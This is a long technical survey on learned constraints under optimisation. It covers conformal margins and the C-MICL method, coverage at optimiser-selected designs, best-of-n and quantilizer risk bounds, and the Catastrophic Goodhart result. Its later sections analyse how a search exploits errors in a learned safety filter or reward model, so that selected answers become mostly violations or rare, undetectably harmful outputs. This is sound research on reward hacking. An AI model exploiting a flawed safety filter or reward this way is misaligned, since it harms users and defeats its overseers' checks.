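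If the engineer can measure the heating at the returned speed of 6.75, they can refit the line with that measurement included. The optimiser then chooses 4.61, where the heating is 21.2. One well-placed label therefore helps more than any of the margins at a limit of 25, and loses less speed than the convex hull. However, it requires a test at a heating of 45.6, which might destroy a real motor, though this doesn't matter in a simulator.

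Trust-region filter methods evaluate the true function near the current solution, fit a local model, and optimise within a small region where that model should be accurate. They then evaluate the true function at the new point and keep the point if it sufficiently improves either the objective or the constraint violation compared with earlier points. Otherwise they shrink the region and try again. Ovalle and colleagues note that these methods usually assume noise-free data, a differentiable model and direct access to the true function. A chatbot's cost model fits none of these assumptions well, because people disagree about harm and each new label takes human work.

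Dynamic Constraint Learning, which Öztekin and colleagues propose, refits without collecting any new labels. At each step it does the following:

1. Select the data points nearest to the current solution.
2. Fit models of increasing complexity to them, and repeat with larger sets of points until the test error stops falling.
3. Optimise within the convex hull of the selected points.
4. Move to the result and start again.

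Öztekin and colleagues tested this on a problem with 100 noisy data points and a known true constraint. A single polynomial fitted to all the data led the optimiser to a point where the constraint value was about 32,293, when it should have been zero or less. The local models did far better, but only 6 of the method's 30 solutions satisfied the true constraint. Test error was not enough to identify those 6. Of the 16 solutions from models with a relative test error below 0.15, 10 broke the constraint. The model with the lowest test error, 0.018, led to a violation of 1.0. This fits the argument about boundaries in the previous section, because the local constraint was active at nearly every solution and had no margin.

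The benefit is clearer in the amount of computation needed. On a diet problem with 5,000 food baskets, local decision trees led to the same basket as a neural network fitted to all the data, but the final optimisation problem had 642 variables instead of 5,091.

### Theorems and heuristics

Split conformal prediction can set a constant margin with guaranteed coverage, but the guarantee holds only for random inputs. The same is true of a margin of q · û(x) if q comes from separate calibration data. Viana and colleagues instead set the margin by cross-validation, which uses all the data for fitting. The simple proof of that guarantee no longer applies, because the errors come from models other than the final one.

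The regression margin and the Gaussian-process chance constraint are exact when their assumptions about the unknown function and the errors hold. The motor violated the regression assumptions, but the violation was not visible in the regression margin. By the balancing argument, quantile regression finds the right quantile given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. With a finite sample, the argument guarantees only that roughly the chosen share of the training points lies below the fit.

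Zhu and Burer prove that their extended hull leads to the true optimal value if safe, noise-free data eventually fill the feasible region, but the theorem gives no failure probability for any particular dataset. Bootstrapped ensembles and the ordinary convex hull are heuristics, and the motor is a counterexample to both. Pessimistic training can make a flexible model as strict as necessary at the inputs that the search finds, but the λ required depends on unmeasured true values. Öztekin and colleagues list a convergence proof and a certificate of feasibility for their method as open problems, and suggest conformal prediction as one way to obtain the certificate. Ovalle and colleagues already claim that a conformal margin protects the optimiser's solution and not just random inputs, but their proof needs an extra independence assumption.

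## Does a margin calibrated on random data hold at the optimiser's solution?

A margin calibrated on random data can hold at the optimiser's solution, but the calibration doesn't guarantee it. Ovalle and colleagues prove a guarantee for accepted designs under an extra independence assumption, and in their tests on a methane reactor the returned designs met the target. Thind and colleagues applied the same kind of margin to the same reactor, and in some runs it covered more than 95% of random designs but as few as 17% of the designs the optimiser returned. The independence assumption is much stronger than it looks, so support for the method comes mostly from experiments.

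### Conformal constraint learning

Ovalle and colleagues' method, Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning (C-MICL), uses the margin q · û(x) from the previous section, where the second model û predicts the size of the first model's error. They score each calibration point by dividing the actual error by the predicted one, which gives |y − ĥ(x)| / û(x), where y is the measured value. They then set q by the split conformal recipe, with these scores in place of the residuals. The optimiser may choose a design only if the whole interval ĥ(x) ± q · û(x) lies in the permitted range.

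For the reactor, the lower end of the interval, which is the predicted flow minus q · û(x), must be at least 50. Suppose q is 1.8, so that about 90% of errors are at most 1.8 times as large as û predicted. A design with a predicted flow of 52 passes if û(x) is 1, because 52 − 1.8 = 50.2, but fails if û(x) is 1.5, because 52 − 2.7 = 49.3. The solver has to encode only the flow model and û, however many calibration points there are.

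When the model is a classifier, C-MICL uses the negative of the model's raw output for the correct class as the score, and doesn't need û. The optimiser may choose an input only if the raw output for every forbidden class is below −q.

The theorem states that

Pr( h(x) ≤ 0 | the padded constraint accepts x ) ≥ 1 − α.

Its proof starts from separate calibration on designs that truly work and designs that truly fail, which gives at least 90% coverage in each group when α = 0.1. It then assumes that, within each group, whether the padded constraint accepts a design is independent of whether the interval contains the true value. Coverage among accepted designs is then a weighted average of two numbers that are both at least 90%. An accepted design's whole interval is in the permitted range, so the design works whenever the interval contains the true value.

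Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that they need such an assumption, because the calibration data determine which designs the optimiser may choose. They consider it reasonable when the calibration data represent the accepted region well, but warn that it may not hold where those data are sparse.

### Testing the independence assumption

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 random reactor designs work and 800 fail, and that coverage is exactly 90% in both groups. For 720 of the failing designs, the interval contains the true flow, which is below 50. The interval therefore extends below 50, and the padded constraint rejects the design. The other 80 failing designs can pass only if the model overestimates their flow. If 30 of them pass, none of those 30 is covered, whereas about 27 should be under the assumption.

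The same result holds for any numbers. Every accepted design that is covered works, so an accepted design that fails is never covered. The assumption can therefore hold only if the padded constraint accepts failing designs with probability zero. The failure rate is then zero, so a theorem that limits it to 10% adds nothing. The part of the assumption about working designs can be true on its own, but it doesn't limit how many failing designs the constraint accepts.

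Separate calibration still guarantees that, on average over calibration sets, the padded constraint accepts at most 10% of randomly drawn failing designs. How much this helps depends on how rare working designs are. In the data of Ovalle and colleagues, the required flow of 50 falls within the top fifth of random designs. If exactly a fifth of designs work and the constraint accepts them all, accepted failures can make up 8% of all designs and accepted successes 20%. Even an accepted design picked at random could then have up to a 29% chance of failing.

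An optimiser searches for the lowest-cost design instead of picking one at random. If less product means a lower cost, it will probably return one of the 30 failing designs in the example.

Ovalle and colleagues suggest calibrating within smaller regions of the input space to make the assumption more plausible. This would bring the guarantee closer to coverage at each individual design, but every region needs its own calibration points. A 90% margin needs at least nine points, so their 200 points could calibrate at most 22 regions, fewer than the 32 created by splitting each of the reactor's five inputs in half.

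### The experiments behind C-MICL

The reactor tests used four kinds of model: a neural network, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest, and a decision tree with a linear model in each leaf. For C-MICL, the researchers fitted each model to 800 noisy data points and kept 200 for calibration. For the competing methods, they used all 1,000 points for fitting. They then drew 100 random sets of costs, solved the optimisation problem for each set, and checked the returned designs against the reactor equations.

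With a 90% target, at least 90% of C-MICL's designs were feasible with every kind of model. No single model without a margin reached the target. Maragno and colleagues' bootstrapped ensembles of 5 to 50 models reached or came close to it only when the models were neural networks. With neural networks, C-MICL's objective values were about 7% worse on average than those of the heuristics, but it found its solutions roughly a hundred times faster than the ensembles. C-MICL also met a 95% target.

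The other test was to find the cheapest food-aid basket from 25 foods that meets 12 nutritional requirements and that a model classes as good or very good to eat. C-MICL was the only method to reach 90%, and costs differed by only about 1%. This test is less demanding than the reactor because there is no formula for palatability. Instead, a basket counted as palatable if a larger neural network, trained on all 5,000 baskets in the dataset, classed it as palatable.

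Ovalle and colleagues also checked coverage on 1,000 fresh random reactor designs. With the neural network and a 90% target, coverage was 95.4% among designs that worked and 89.3% among designs that failed. They present these results as support for the theorem's assumptions. The results do support the claim of good coverage in both groups, even though they set q using both groups together. But the independence assumption is about accepted designs, and this check doesn't separate accepted designs from rejected ones.

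The evidence for C-MICL is therefore the feasibility of the designs it returned. Each case study used one fixed calibration set, and the reported confidence intervals reflect only the draw of 100 sets of costs, so they don't measure how much the result would change with new training and calibration data.

### Exact coverage, any failure rate

Thind and colleagues prove that coverage at random inputs puts no limit on selected risk. Their example uses the square of designs described earlier, with u and v between 0 and 1 and the true constraint h = u + v − 1 ≤ 0. The model is now ĥ = v − 1, which still omits u. Its residual is u, which is uniform between 0 and 1 when designs are drawn uniformly from the square.

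With 99 calibration points and α = 0.1, the margin q is the 90th smallest of 99 uniform random numbers, or about 0.9. Coverage is exactly 90%, averaged over calibration sets. The padded constraint, v − 1 + q ≤ 0, allows any design with v up to 1 − q, or about 0.1.

The optimiser minimises βu − v, where β varies from one objective to the next. Every objective rewards a large v, so the solution always lies on the edge v = 1 − q. On that edge the true constraint value is

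h = u + (1 − q) − 1 = u − q.

If β is positive, the optimiser chooses u = 0, where h is about −0.9 and the design is safe. If β is negative, it chooses u = 1, where h is about 0.1 and the design fails. The selected risk is therefore the share of objectives with a negative β, which can be anything from 0 to 1 without affecting coverage.

Lowering α here makes the violation smaller but no less frequent. With 999 calibration points and α = 0.01, the margin q is about 0.99. The design at u = 1 still fails because q is always below 1, but it fails by about 0.01 instead of 0.1. Violations can also be large, as in the earlier example with five bad reactor designs, where the returned design missed the required flow by 3 whenever the margin was zero.

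The model is never too strict anywhere in the square, but the result doesn't depend on that. The least-squares model, ĥ = v − ½, gives the same result because a constant conformal margin cancels any constant shift in the model. The least-squares residuals are all lower by ½, so the margin is lower by ½ too, and the padded constraint doesn't change.

The proof is about constant margins, and C-MICL's margin, which scales with û, can do much better here. If û learns that the error is u, every score is 1, so q = 1 and the padded constraint becomes v − 1 + u ≤ 0. This is the true constraint, so the optimiser can't accept a failing design. But if nobody recorded u, û can at best predict the average error, ½, everywhere. The scores are then 2u, q is about 1.8, and the margin is again about 0.9. Scaling the margin therefore helps only if û can predict how the first model's error varies between designs.

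### Coverage at returned decisions

A constructed example can't show how often this happens in practice, so Thind and colleagues also ran simulations. They used the methane reactor; the Williams–Otto chemical plant, which has to produce a minimum product flow; and the Hanoi water network, where every junction needs a pressure head of at least 30 metres. They ran each problem five times, with 200 objectives per run. The table gives the average share of returned decisions that broke the true constraint.

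| | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.488 | 0.366 | 0.507 |
| 90% conformal margin | 0.485 | 0.352 | 0.485 |

The margin covered between 88.9% and 94.0% of random inputs, close to its target, yet between a third and a half of the returned decisions failed. In 6 of the 15 runs, slightly more decisions failed with the margin than without it. In four of those six, the margin was positive, so it made the constraint stricter. A stricter constraint can increase failures when it rules out a safe decision and the next best accepted decision fails.

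The models were quantile fits, already biased towards caution, so the conformal step added only a small margin. On the Williams–Otto plant, this margin never exceeded 0.008, against a required flow of 0.64. The small difference between the rows therefore doesn't show that margins are useless.

The choice of objectives also matters. The appendix describes five equally common families of objectives, and two of them steer the solver towards calibration points where the model was especially lenient. If this test used that mixture, as the appendix indicates, the steered objectives could account for every failure on the Williams–Otto plant, but not on the other two problems. There, even if every steered objective led to a failure, about 14% of the others must have done so too.

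A separate experiment avoids this difficulty by drawing costs at random, as Ovalle and colleagues did. It compares coverage at random inputs, at returned decisions, and at random inputs about as close to the padded boundary as the returned decisions. If closeness to the boundary alone weakened the margins, coverage would be low at both the returned decisions and the random inputs near the boundary. The table shows the coverage ranges over five repetitions on the methane reactor, with a target of 0.90.

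| Model and margin | Random inputs | Random, near boundary | Returned decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, constant margin | 0.91 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.53–0.71 |
| Neural network, constant margin | 0.96–0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.60 |
| Neural network, C-MICL margin | 0.96–0.99 | 0.79–0.93 | 0.17–0.46 |
| Formula, C-MICL margin | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.80–1.00 |

In the first three rows, coverage is much lower at the returned decisions than at other points near the boundary, so the optimiser's choice along the boundary must account for most of the loss. Thind and colleagues found the same pattern on the Williams–Otto plant with constant margins. Over all six combinations of problem, model and margin, coverage at the returned decisions was below 0.90 in 26 of 30 runs. (Reweighting the calibration data can't repair this when the constraint is active, because random inputs have no chance of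 landing exactly on the boundary.)

The last row, which uses a symbolic formula as the model, is the exception. C-MICL's margin covered at least 94% of the returned decisions in four repetitions and 80% in the fifth. Three of the repetitions produced no other boundary points, so the comparison with those points is weak.

Coverage of 17% means that at most 83% of the designs failed. An uncovered design can still meet the true constraint if it has enough slack in the padded one. The failure rate is close to this limit when the padded constraint is nearly always active.

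To check that the objective causes the loss, the researchers added a penalty that pulls the solution towards a fixed safe point:

c(x) + (λ/d) · Σ ((xⱼ − x_safe,ⱼ) / rⱼ)²,

where d is the number of inputs and rⱼ is the range of input j. The safe point is the average of the training inputs with the lowest 15% of true constraint values. As λ rose from 0 to 1,000, coverage rose too, reaching 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. This fits the explanation, but part of the result is automatic. With a strong enough penalty, every objective returns nearly the same design, and full coverage then shows only that the model isn't too lenient around that design.

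### The price of a smaller α

An obvious response is to ask for more coverage than necessary, in the hope that coverage at the optimiser's solution will still be high enough. Thind and colleagues tried this on the reactor with constant margins.

| α | Coverage at returned decisions, formula | Coverage at returned decisions, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53–0.71 | 0.19–0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.58–0.78 | 0.46–0.74 |
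| 0.02 | 0.63–0.80 | 0.46–0.84 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.76–0.96 |

With the formula, coverage was full at α = 0.01, but the objective values were 19.9% to 25.7% worse than at α = 0.10. At α = 0.02 they were only about 3% to 4% worse, but at least a fifth of the returned decisions were still uncovered. With the neural network, α = 0.01 made the objective values 3.3% to 11.8% worse, and coverage still fell 3 to 23 percentage points short of its 99% target.

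The random calibration data don't show where the jump will come. At α = 0.02, the formula's margin covered 96.5% of random inputs, which looks fine. An engineer would have to run the simulator at the returned designs to discover that α = 0.02 was too weak and 0.01 was enough.

### Margins at equal cost

Any method looks safe if its margin is large enough, so Thind and colleagues also compared methods after adjusting them all to lose the same amount of objective value. The largest amount they tested was what C-MICL loses at its published setting. The table shows the share of returned decisions that failed when every method lost that amount, averaged over up to five runs.

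| Method | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MICL | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| C-MICL, refitted with new data | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Larger constant margin | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Constant margin from a smaller α | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Margin scaled by the gap between two quantile fits | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Box around the training data | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
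| Thind and colleagues' correction | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

A larger constant margin did better than C-MICL on all three problems, and at two smaller budgets. Widening the margin where û predicted large errors therefore worked less well than keeping it constant. One likely reason is that û is trained on the same inputs as the main model, and the optimiser exploits errors that don't show up on those inputs.

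The refitted version supports this. Its û was also trained on labelled data from 100 returned decisions and 2,000 points near the padded boundary. On the reactor, the extra data cut C-MICL's failure rate from 33% to 12% without changing the form of the margin. On the Hanoi network, they made almost no difference, so better-placed data aren't always enough.

Thind and colleagues' correction uses the same 2,100 points. It fits a smooth function that lies above about 90% of the errors left after the conformal margin, averages this function with a constant, and adds a multiple of the result to the constraint. Across all budgets, it had no more failures than the competing method in 57 of 62 comparisons, and significantly fewer in 53. But most of the competing methods didn't have the extra labels, and only the comparison with the refitted C-MICL separates the benefit of the labels from that of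 the correction.

The correction's advantage also depends on the budget and the problem. On the reactor, at a quarter of the full budget, it still failed 42% of the time, slightly more often than the box or a smaller α. On the Hanoi network, where the model was already very accurate, three simpler methods beat the correction at the full budget.

On the reactor and the Williams–Otto plant, every setting of the convex hull of the training data exceeded the largest budget in this comparison in every run. The hull also did not make the decisions reliably safe, since between 4.5% and 31.5% of the decisions it returned failed, depending on the run and the setting.

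### Why the two studies disagree about the reactor

Ovalle and colleagues found at least 90% of C-MICL's reactor designs feasible. In the equal-cost study, a third of C-MICL's designs failed at the same published setting. That study used quantile-fitted formulas as models, and 40% of its objectives were the ones that steer towards lenient errors. Those objectives could account for all of the failures, so the 33% failure rate is weak evidence of how C-MICL performs with ordinary prices.

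The coverage experiment is harder to reconcile with the original result. It used the same kind of random costs, a neural network of the same size (two hidden layers of 32 units), ordinary squared loss and C-MICL's margin, but coverage at the returned decisions was at most 46% in every repetition.

Measurement noise could explain part of the gap. Ovalle and colleagues added random noise to their flow measurements, while Thind and colleagues describe no such noise. Noise makes the calibration residuals larger, which widens the margin, but it doesn't affect whether a design works. If the noise and the model's error are both normal with the same spread, a 90% margin for the absolute residual is 1.645 × √2 = 2.33 standard deviations of the model's error. The model would be too lenient by more than this margin at only 1% of random designs. The margin would therefore be much more cautious than its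 90% level suggests, which could offset some of the effect of the search.

The original tests also counted feasible designs, while the coverage experiment counted designs at which the margin exceeded the error. Coverage could be low and feasibility high if the padded constraint had slack at many returned designs. Such slack seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because minimising cost usually pushes a design towards the lowest flow allowed.

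Results also varied between repetitions and models. Ovalle and colleagues used only one calibration set, so they may have drawn a favourable one by chance, although C-MICL met its target with four kinds of model. They also used a global solver that stops within 1% of the best possible objective value, whereas the coverage experiment used a local solver with 12 starting points. If anything, a global search should be better at finding the model's lenient errors, which makes the disagreement more puzzling.

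None of the experiments changes these factors one at a time, so the cause remains open. The later study is a recent preprint with only three benchmarks, and its equal-cost comparison uses only quantile-fitted models. The code for C-MICL is public, so a direct test would be fairly simple. It would repeat the original reactor experiment with many fresh datasets, with and without measurement noise, and record both coverage and feasibility at the returned designs.

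## How much does a guarantee weaken as the search gets harder?

If a search draws n random candidates and keeps the one with the best score, the result is at most n times as likely to be unsafe as a single random candidate. A guarantee about random candidates therefore still applies to a search with small n, but its bound on the chance of an unsafe result is n times larger. The guarantee doesn't apply to exact optimisers, such as the solvers in the reactor studies, because they can return designs that random sampling would never produce.

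The formulas start from a reference distribution P. For a reactor, P could be the distribution of random designs behind the calibration data. For a chatbot, it could be the distribution of the language model's answers before optimisation. A candidate is a violation if it passes the learned constraint but breaks the true one, and p is the probability that a single draw from P is a violation. Optimisation replaces P with a distribution P*, and the selected risk r is the probability of a violation under P*. The largest possible r depends on p and on how far P* has moved from P.

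### Three ways to measure the move

The likelihood ratio w(x) = P*(x)/P(x) is the number of times more probable an output x has become. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, build on a standard identity: the average of any loss under P* equals its average under P once each output's loss is multiplied by w(x). Let V(x) be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The identity then gives

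r = E_P[ w(x) · V(x) ].

The simplest measure of the move is the largest value of w, written β. Replacing w with β can only increase the right-hand side, so

r ≤ βp.

If no output has become more than five times as probable, violations are at most five times as common.

The chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_P[(w − 1)²], is the average squared distance of the ratio from 1. It tolerates a large ratio on a few outputs as long as those outputs were rare under P. The bound is

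r ≤ p + √( p(1 − p) χ² ).

The proof uses the fact that w averages 1 under P. This means w − 1 averages zero, so r − p = E_P[(w − 1)(V − p)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this difference is at most the root mean square of w − 1, which is √χ², times the root mean square of V − p, which is √(p(1 − p)). Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove the bound this way for language models with a learned safety filter. Their reference distribution contains only the answers that pass the filter.

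The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln w over the outputs that the optimised system produces. The logarithm makes it forgiving, since an output that becomes a million times as probable has a ln w of only 13.8. To get a bound, sort the outputs into violations and everything else, and look only at how the probability of each group changes. This gives the binary divergence

d(r‖p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

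The KL divergence equals E_P[w ln w]. Because w ln w is convex, replacing w with its average within each group can't increase this expectation. So d(r‖p) ≤ KL, and the bound is the largest r that satisfies this inequality. The bound has no simple formula, but a computer can find it quickly.

Prinster and colleagues point out that a cap of β on the ratio also limits the KL divergence and related divergences. KL is at most ln β, and χ² is at most β − 1. But a small KL divergence doesn't cap the ratio, because P* can have a tiny KL divergence from P and still contain an output that has become a billion times as probable.

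### Best of 16

Suppose a chatbot draws n answers from P and returns the one with the highest score. Give each answer a rank u, the share of reference answers that score lower. If there are no ties, the rank of a random answer is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹. Since the density for a random answer is 1, nuⁿ⁻¹ is also the likelihood ratio, and the three measures follow:

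- β = n, because the ratio is largest at u = 1.
- χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), by integrating the squared ratio.
- KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n answers.

For n = 16 these come to 16, 7.26 and 1.84. Suppose 1% of reference answers are violations. In the worst case, every violation scores higher than every safe answer, so the chatbot returns a violation whenever the 16 draws include one. This has probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 0.149. The table compares this worst case with the bounds.

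| Answers drawn | Worst case | Ratio bound | Chi-squared bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.149 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.474 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 0.924 | above 1 | above 1 | 0.99 |

The ratio bound is nearly exact for small n. Beyond 50 answers the chi-squared bound is tighter, but by then the worst case is already about 40%.

The KL bound is so loose because most of the divergence in best-of-16 sampling comes from favouring some safe answers over others. Only 0.27 of the 1.84 comes from the rise in violations from 1% to 14.9%. A different optimiser with the same total divergence could raise the violation rate to 55% if it left the relative frequencies of the safe answers unchanged. A bound based only on KL divergence can't distinguish the two optimisers, so it has to allow for the higher rate.

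The bounds differ even more when the target is strict. Suppose a developer wants a risk of at most 1% after best-of-16 sampling. The ratio bound requires a violation rate of at most 1 in 1,600 before selection. The chi-squared bound requires about 1 in 73,000, and the KL bound about 1 in 10⁸². No test could establish a rate that low, so a KL divergence of this size can't support a strict safety target on its own.

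*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling when a model has finitely many possible answers, although developers often quote it as exact. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above is exact when scores are continuous, so that no single answer has positive probability. For a real language model, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. With 16 draws and no answer more likely than one in a million, the gap is below 0.0005. An overestimate is harmless here because it only makes the KL bound more conservative.

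The ratio bound doesn't depend on how the draws are ranked, so it holds for any scoring rule, with or without ties. The returned answer is one of the n draws, and the chance that at least one of them is a violation is at most np.

Each extra draw also adds less benefit than the one before. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n answers beats a single reference answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from 16 draws to 64 raises this limit from 94.1% to 98.5%, but it raises the worst-case risk from 15% to 47%.

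The same arithmetic applies to the conformal margins of the previous section. A 90% margin guarantees only that p averages at most 10% over calibration sets. If an engineer draws 16 fresh random designs and builds the cheapest one that passes, the worst-case failure rate is 81%. Bringing the ratio bound down to 1% would require a miss rate of 1 in 1,600, which takes at least 1,599 calibration points.

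All these figures use one value of p, but a chatbot's violation rate varies between prompts. The ratio bound still holds on average, and uneven rates lower the worst-case violation rate. If a tenth of prompts have a violation rate of 10% and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but best-of-16 sampling returns a violation at most 8% of the time.

### When the worst case happens

Extra draws add no risk if scores are unrelated to violations. Otherwise, their effect on risk depends on whether most of the very highest-scoring answers violate the constraint or satisfy it.

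Wachi and colleagues give a lower bound on the risk. For any score t, the search returns a violation if at least one violation scores above t and no safe accepted answer does. If 1% of draws are violations that outscore every safe answer, the risk is 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500. They also construct cases in which the safety model and the reward model both have arbitrarily small average errors, but a large enough search still returns a violation almost every time.

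A harder search can favour violations even when they are worse on average. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of candidates are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The safe candidates have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones. A single draw that passes the filter is unsafe about 2.3% of the time. With 8,192 draws, the accepted candidate with the highest estimated reward is unsafe 99.96% of the time, because almost all the largest errors belong to unsafe candidates. Wachi and colleagues prove that this probability approaches 100% as the number of draws grows, provided the true rewards are bounded and the errors have normal tails that are wider for violations. If the safe candidates have the wider tail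 instead, drawing more candidates can make the result safer.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that fixes the ratio in advance. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantilizer ranks the reference distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. (This q is a fraction and has nothing to do with the margin q.) Every output in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as probable, and all others become impossible. The ratio bound then gives

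r ≤ p/q.

With q = 1/16 and p = 0.01, the cap is again 0.16, and the risk reaches it if every violation lies in the top sixteenth. If q is no larger than p, violations can fill the whole top fraction, so the bound no longer limits the risk.

The same argument limits the average harm, provided harm is never negative. According to MIRI, picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the reference distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

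For a given cap on the ratio, a quantilizer achieves the highest possible average score. Any other rule leaves some output in the top fraction below the cap, so moving probability there from a lower-scoring output would raise the average. Best-of-16 sampling has the same cap of 16, but its average rank is 94.1%, against 96.9% for the quantilizer. To approximate a quantilizer, a developer can draw 160 answers and return one of the top 10 at random. The top 10 contain at most as many violations as the full 160, which contain 160p on average, so the chance of returning a violation is at most 160p/10 = 16p.

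The guarantee is only as good as the reference distribution. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust a distribution based on human behaviour, because a teacher may forget to penalise some failures but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. That argument is weaker for a language model, whose frequent mistakes may be unfamiliar to the people writing the rules.

Repeated decisions can weaken the guarantee further. If a system picks from the top tenth at each of five steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10⁵ times as probable. This matters when the harm comes from the whole sequence rather than from any one action. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of repeated decisions. It assumes that costs are independent and gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of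 the problem.

Wachi and colleagues use a softer rule. They clip the scores to a fixed range R, then maximise the average score minus (b/2)χ², where b sets the strength of the penalty. This makes each accepted answer at most 1 + R/b times as probable as it was after filtering alone. Suppose 2.5% of accepted answers are violations, as in their simulation, with R = 4 and b = 1. Their chi-squared bound limits the risk to 34%. The simpler ratio bound also applies, because the ratio is at most 5, and it limits the risk to 12.5%. Neither limit depends on how many candidates the system draws. Even a system that ignored the scores would return violations 2.5% of the time.

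### Exact optimisers

An exact optimiser can have a very large ratio even in a finite space. Suppose it always returns the same design from a grid of a million, and P is uniform over the grid. The ratio is then a million, so the ratio bound is below 1 only if fewer than one design in a million is a violation, which on this grid means none.

In a continuous space the ratio has no upper bound. A single point has probability zero under any continuous P, so an optimiser that always returns one point moves the distribution infinitely far by all three measures. Thind and colleagues prove that spreading the solutions out with random objectives doesn't help when the learned constraint is active. Every solution then lies on the padded boundary, where ĥ takes one exact value set by the margin. Only countably many values of ĥ can have positive probability under P, and if the calibration residuals have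 a continuous distribution, the probability that the margin matches one of them is zero. The boundary therefore has probability zero under P and probability one under P*.

The likelihood ratio is still infinite on the boundary even if the constraint is active for only a fixed share of the objectives. In one of Thind and colleagues' studies, 70% of the decisions for the Williams–Otto plant were on the boundary.

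The decisions can still be safe when the ratio is infinite, but p gives no information about whether they are. Even p = 0 would not help, because P can give zero probability to the designs that fail. An engineer could restore a finite ratio by taking the best of 1,000 random designs instead of running a solver. The objective value would be worse, especially with many inputs, because random designs rarely come close to the corners where the best solutions often lie.

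### A margin for every candidate

A different way to allow for the search is to make the margin large enough for all candidates at once. Then it doesn't matter which one the optimiser picks. Suppose there are N candidates and each error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which means that the chance of an error above t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²). By adding up these chances, the probability that any of the N errors exceeds t is at most N·exp(−t²/2σ²). Setting this equal to α and solving for t gives the margin

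t = σ√( 2 ln(N/α) ).

The table shows this margin at α = 0.05. For comparison, the last column gives the margin when the chance of an error above t is only known to be at most 1/t².

| Candidates | Sub-Gaussian errors | Errors with a 1/t² tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45σ | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.45σ | 141 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.80σ | 4,472 |

If the errors are sub-Gaussian, the margin required for a million candidates is only 2.4 times the margin required for one. The margin grows much faster with the heavier tail, in proportion to the square root of the number of candidates, and soon rules out every useful design.

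For 1,000 candidates with independent normal errors, the earlier calculation gave a margin of 3.88 standard deviations. The new figure of 4.45 is larger because the exponential bound overstates the normal tail, but the bound holds for any sub-Gaussian errors, including correlated ones.

The formula requires that the list of candidates not depend on the model's errors. An optimiser that follows the slope of the learned constraint breaks this requirement, because it chooses each new candidate using a model that contains those errors. N must then count every design the optimiser could have reached, not just those it visited. The value of σ must also be valid for every candidate on the list, including those in regions with little calibration data.

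### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers of language models usually control the search with a KL penalty. If errors are sub-Gaussian and average zero under P, the penalty helps limit their average under P*, which is at most σ√(2·KL). For best-of-16 sampling this bound is 1.92σ, close to the true average of 1.77σ when the errors are normal and the score consists only of error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence from the reference model can give no protection when the learned reward is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some other model has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below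 ε. The proof covers text generation in which the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value of the answers is light-tailed, its average under such models approaches the reference model's average as ε shrinks, so the average learned reward can rise without limit while the average true value barely changes.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of the reference model's reward exceeding t is 1/t², so that answers with a reward above a million have probability 10⁻¹². If the optimised model produces such answers once in 10,000 times, the average reward rises by at least 100, but the KL divergence from the reference is less than 0.002, because the model behaves like the reference the rest of the time. With an exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ, the same change would bring the divergence to about 100.

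The KL bound limits how often a model violates a safety constraint, however heavy the tails of the harm distribution, because each violation counts as 1 no matter how bad it is. In the example, a violation rate of 1% could rise to no more than 1.6%. The bound doesn't limit the average harm if harm is heavy-tailed, because one answer in 10,000 can do any amount of damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post about the same theorem, notes that an observer who sees only the actions of a model with such rare, very harmful answers might not be able to tell it from the reference model.

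Kwa and colleagues prove that these models exist, but not that training finds them. They say that the outcome depends on the training process, and that the reward and the KL divergence will more likely both grow. They also prove that weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit.

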